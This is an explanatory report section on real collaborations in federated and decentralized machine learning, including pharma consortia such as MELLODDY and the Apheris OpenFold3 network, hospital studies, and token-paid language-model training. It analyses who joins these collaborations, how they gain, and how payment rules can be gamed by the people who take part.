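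## What have real collaborations between self-interested parties shown?

In most of the evidence so far, researchers decided who took part and how they behaved. Some drug companies, hospitals and owners of spare computing power have decided for themselves whether to take part and how to behave, with their own data or money at stake. They rarely publish enough detail to test a theorem, but the record of these collaborations shows who joins, on what terms and whether they come back.

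### Ten drug companies

MELLODDY ran from 2019 to 2022 with European public funding and brought together ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK. Each wanted to use a molecule's structure to predict its results in assays, which are laboratory tests of properties such as whether the molecule acts on a protein or how the body absorbs it. According to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), the firms together held more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules.

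The firms kept their molecules and measurements secret. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that they even kept secret how similar one firm's molecules were to another's. This rules out many methods for forming groups, which require information about whose data are similar or who would benefit from whose data. It also complicates testing, because the same molecule could be in one firm's training data and another's test data. Each firm therefore had to split its own molecules by a rule it could apply without seeing anyone else's.

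All ten firms trained one shared part of the model, which turns a molecule into a list of numbers. Each firm then used that list in private models for its own assays, as *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) describes. This is a form of personalisation, so no firm had to compromise on its own assays. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how the platform used secure aggregation to combine the firms' gradients.

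MELLODDY compared each firm's results with those of models the firm had trained alone, which is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to join. All ten firms improved on their own classification models, their regression models or both, so a firm could have gained on one type of model and lost on the other.

The gains were small. According to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, joint training closed 4% of the gap between a firm's own score and a perfect score for classification, and 2% for regression. The firms' own classification models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, so a firm at 0.70 would have moved to about 0.712. Joint training was more useful for unfamiliar molecules. Conformal efficiency, which measures how often a model can give a single answer while keeping its error rate below a set limit, rose by a median of 12%. A company's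 private data tend to be clean but limited to the kinds of molecules it works on (*Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*), so other firms' data help most outside that range.

The average firm had access to about ten times as much data as it held. In the model of Karimireddy and colleagues, where everyone's data are interchangeable, ten times the data would remove 68% of the avoidable error. MELLODDY's 4% is a share of all the error, including the part that comes from noisy assays, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the difference is so large that most of a rival's data probably did little for a firm's own assays. In the results paper, adding more data kept improving the models, but by less and less.

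### Who gained most from MELLODDY

In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, says that firms that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed less gained more. The review *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* reports that even the largest contributors benefited. Both can be true, as the theory predicts. If data were interchangeable, a firm that held 40% of the pool would multiply its data by 2.5 and remove 37% of its avoidable error, while a firm with 2% would multiply its data by 50 and remove 86%. The large hospital also gained far less than the small ones in Donahue and Kleinberg's four-hospital example with personalised models.

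MELLODDY therefore fits the predictions that personalisation makes joining worthwhile for everybody and that large participants have the weakest reason to join. A modest legal or computing cost could cancel a 4% gain. The blog post *Paper comment* (2023) describes getting the project started as painful. Its writer took part in some very early discussions and was once supervised by the project's leader.

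MELLODDY provides little evidence about the other decisions. The firms' datasets were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any firm held back its best data. Secure aggregation would also have hidden a distorted update and prevented the server from scoring or charging individual firms.

The gains were markedly larger for assays of safety and of how the body processes a drug. A likely reason is that firms run similar tests for these properties but choose their own disease targets. Rivalry also seems weaker here. In eTRANSAFE, another European project, companies shared more than 10,000 drug safety studies outright, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. Firms that share safety studies presumably gain little from a rival's mistakes about safety, so they have less reason to distort what they send.

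### Five firms and a model of protein structure

A later consortium, run by the company Apheris, published much larger gains in co-folding, which means predicting the three-dimensional shape that a protein and a drug molecule take when they bind. Public archives hold more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, the chemist Pat Walters notes that drug companies hold thousands of such structures but don't publish them because of concerns about intellectual property, and he welcomes the consortium as a way around this.

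AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the founding members, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with three new pharma contributors* (2025). The five firms continued training OpenFold3, an open-source co-folding model, on 20,167 private structures, then tested it on 1,056 structures they had held back. The table combines figures from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* and *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*.

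| Model | Accurate where protein and drug meet | Drug in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before joint training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Five-firm model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The joint model was also 10 to 11 points ahead of the best public model on both measures, far more than chance would explain with 1,056 structures. But a firm can use a public model without joining a collaboration, and can train it further on its own structures. The relevant comparison is therefore with the model each firm could build alone, tested on the kind of structures that firm works with.

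Apheris reports that the joint model beat every model trained on a single firm's data. However, the test structures came from all five firms. If each firm supplied an equal share, four fifths of the structures used to test each single-firm model came from that firm's rivals, which put the single-firm models at a disadvantage. The NIH and UCL's test of their model for muscle disorders had the same problem.

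The firms' later behaviour is better evidence that they gained. Each could use its private data to compare the joint model with its own, and three of the five (AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson) then signed up, along with AstraZeneca, for a second project, AISB Bind, which will predict how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. Astex and Takeda are not among its founding partners, but they may have had other priorities.

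### How the five firms shared the work

The arrangement made contributions roughly equal, which avoided most of the dispute about fairness that followed MELLODDY. Each firm supplied several thousand structures and 16 high-end graphics processors, and the 80 processors ran for nearly a month, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. The server waited for all five updates before averaging them, so that a faster firm couldn't take more steps and pull the model towards its own data. When contributions are equal, giving everyone the same model is fair by nearly every standard, including the Shapley value.

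When firms wait for everyone to finish, a slow participant delays the others. In Apheris' example, four firms finish a step in two minutes and the fifth takes 24 seconds longer, which leaves the others' processors idle for 40 minutes over 100 rounds. The consortium let a firm enter a training cycle only after its computers and security approvals were ready, rather than charging firms for delays. A firm that wasn't ready had to wait for the next cycle.

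Firms that contribute the agreed amount to a project receive the full model and by contract own its weights, while firms that contribute nothing don't receive it. This is a simple way of using the model as a reward. As in the ten-participant example with a minimum contribution, the project doesn't need payments or deliberately worse models.

Werner and colleagues predicted that two firms selling predictions to the same customers would refuse to share fully. The drug companies did share fully, most likely because they don't sell the predictions but use them to look for different drugs. A rival with the same model still doesn't know which molecules a firm is testing. The firms also have a common rival in Google. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that they fund open protein models partly to avoid depending on it.

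The firms did not let anyone inspect their structures, so the consortium relied on each to prepare its data honestly. They agreed on a common format and quality thresholds, and each checked its own data against them. They resolved discrepancies in technical meetings and by running tests on each firm's own computers. These checks would catch mistakes more reliably than they would catch deliberate distortion. But five named companies under contract, which may want to work together again, risk far more by cheating than the anonymous participants in most theoretical models do.

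### Choosing partners

Collaborations often screen participants before they join instead of scoring them during training. The drug company Eli Lilly lets other firms use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they allow Lilly to train the models on their data. More than 600 companies applied and about 50 had been accepted by April 2026, according to Amsen. Lilly interviews applicants about how rigorous their science is and whether the models suit their needs, partly to avoid lopsided participation.

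The screening is one answer to the unravelling that Capitaine and colleagues studied, because it can keep out participants with poor data. It also shows a real group refusing new members, as individual stability assumes it can, although Lilly alone decides who joins, rather than the platform's members choosing one another. The large number of applicants suggests that many firms value access to a big company's models more than the data they would give up, as the theory predicts for small participants.

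The AISB network lets its members choose partners separately for each project. The four firms in AISB Bind bring structures, measurements of how strongly molecules bind, and results from mass screening, so they have grouped themselves partly by what they can add to each other's data. Many of the proposed algorithms instead group participants whose data are alike. The members of FAITE, a pilot among five companies that work on antibodies and other biological drugs, measure similar things but under different conditions and in different formats, as Amsen reports. The pilot is meant to find out whether they can train together at all.

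Some participants doubt that pooling existing data is the best approach. Ola Engkvist, who worked on MELLODDY at AstraZeneca, told Amsen that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data, and that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, which does this. Pooling can't supply measurements that no participant has made, and drug companies have mostly studied molecules relevant to known diseases. Publishing new data also removes the need to decide who gets the model, but it lets companies use the data without contributing.

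One firm can weigh these options differently for different problems. AstraZeneca, for example, took part in MELLODDY, supports open data through Ligand-AI, and is a founding partner of AISB Bind. A model in which each participant decides once whether to join does not describe this well.

### Hospitals

The best site-by-site evidence from hospitals is still the study by Burkhart and colleagues, in which federated averaging helped none of the three US health systems. All three had plenty of their own data, so the result fits the pooling threshold and gives large hospitals little reason to join for accuracy alone.

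The drug companies also had large datasets, yet all ten of MELLODDY's participants gained something. One difference is that MELLODDY let each firm keep its own final models, while the three health systems tested a single averaged model. Nearly all the centres in the simulated blood donation network also gained from personalised training. The data and tasks differ too much for a controlled comparison, but these results are consistent with the theory that personalisation makes joining worthwhile for large participants.

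The hospital studies provide less evidence about the other decisions because researchers designed the training and trained the comparison models. Hospitals also seldom lose business when another hospital's diagnoses improve, so they have less reason than drug companies to hold back data or distort their updates. Their main problem is deciding whether joining is worthwhile, and small sites such as UCL have the most to gain.

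### Strangers paid in tokens

Open training of language models raises different problems. Anyone with a suitable computer can take part, nobody signs a contract, and participants earn tokens, a digital currency they can sell. They don't contribute private data and mostly don't need the finished model. The pooling threshold therefore doesn't matter to them, and they join if the tokens are worth more than they spend on electricity and hardware.

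In an early contest on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for computing work, each participant trained a whole language model alone. The models had between 700 million and 14 billion parameters, and some beat established baselines. But *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rewards went to the winner, which encouraged participants to hoard their models. Anyone who published a good half-trained model would have given the others a better starting point. This is the clearest real case of participants holding back their contributions, and it happened because they were paid to beat each other, as the theory of competing firms predicts.

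Quinque and colleagues redesigned the system so that participants train one model together, with each machine handling part of it. A participant with one part has no complete model to keep to itself. But each machine's work depends on what the others pass to it, which makes individual contributions harder to measure.

Another system on the same network, Gauntlet, has everyone send updates to a shared model, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe. It scores each participant in several steps:

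1. A quick filter checks whether the participant is online, reliable and in step with the others.
2. The system measures the model's loss before and after applying the participant's update alone. The more the loss falls, the higher the score.
3. A rating system called OpenSkill, designed for games with many players, combines a participant's results over time, much as a reputation score does.
4. A further check ensures that participants do unique work.

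The last check is needed because anyone can register. Suppose an update lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.98 and so scores 0.02. A second participant that copied the update would also score 0.02, although the copy adds nothing. Without the check, one person could also register many accounts and collect payment for the same work under each name. Qi and Zhu found this problem with fake identities in Shapley payments.

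Measuring the loss directly makes it hard to profit from random or harmful updates, but a score based only on loss can reward participants for exaggerating their updates. Take a model with one weight $x$ and the loss $(x-1)^2$, starting at $x=0$. An honest step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, and a step three times as large lowers it by 0.51. The reduction keeps growing until the step is ten times the honest one, then shrinks to zero at twenty times. A system that scores updates this way therefore also has to limit their size or check how they combine with everyone else's.

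Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, paying participants in real tokens and without controlling who registered or what hardware they used. The model was competitive with others for the number of training steps it took. Payments can therefore persuade strangers to do useful work for a common model, as the theory of payments predicts. However, the comparison leaves out the cost and duration of training, and 1.2 billion parameters is small for a language model.

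Paying participants by the amount of data they contribute would be a worse rule. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes LimaCost, a method that values each training example by its effect on the model's weights. A model trained on a small set of high-value examples followed instructions better than one trained on a much larger unfiltered set. Participants paid per example would have a reason to send the unfiltered set.

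*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes to reward participants with a share of the model in proportion to the training they contribute. It argues that because computing costs money, people will contribute only to models they expect to be valuable, and that those with cheap electricity or efficient hardware will earn the most. If few people expect a model to succeed, few will train it, so it faces the same kind of tipping point as a federated group growing from nothing.

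Proportional shares can also lead participants to contribute too much. Suppose ten identical participants compete for shares in a model worth 100 regardless of how much they contribute, and each unit of computing costs 1. Each participant adds computing until one more unit would win it only 1 of extra value, so at equilibrium each contributes 9 units. Together they spend 90 to win 100, and each gains 1. In a real project, more computing would also make the model more valuable, so less of the spending would be wasted. This overcontribution is the opposite of free-riding and resembles the excess contributions that Alkarmi and colleagues found under the Shapley rule.
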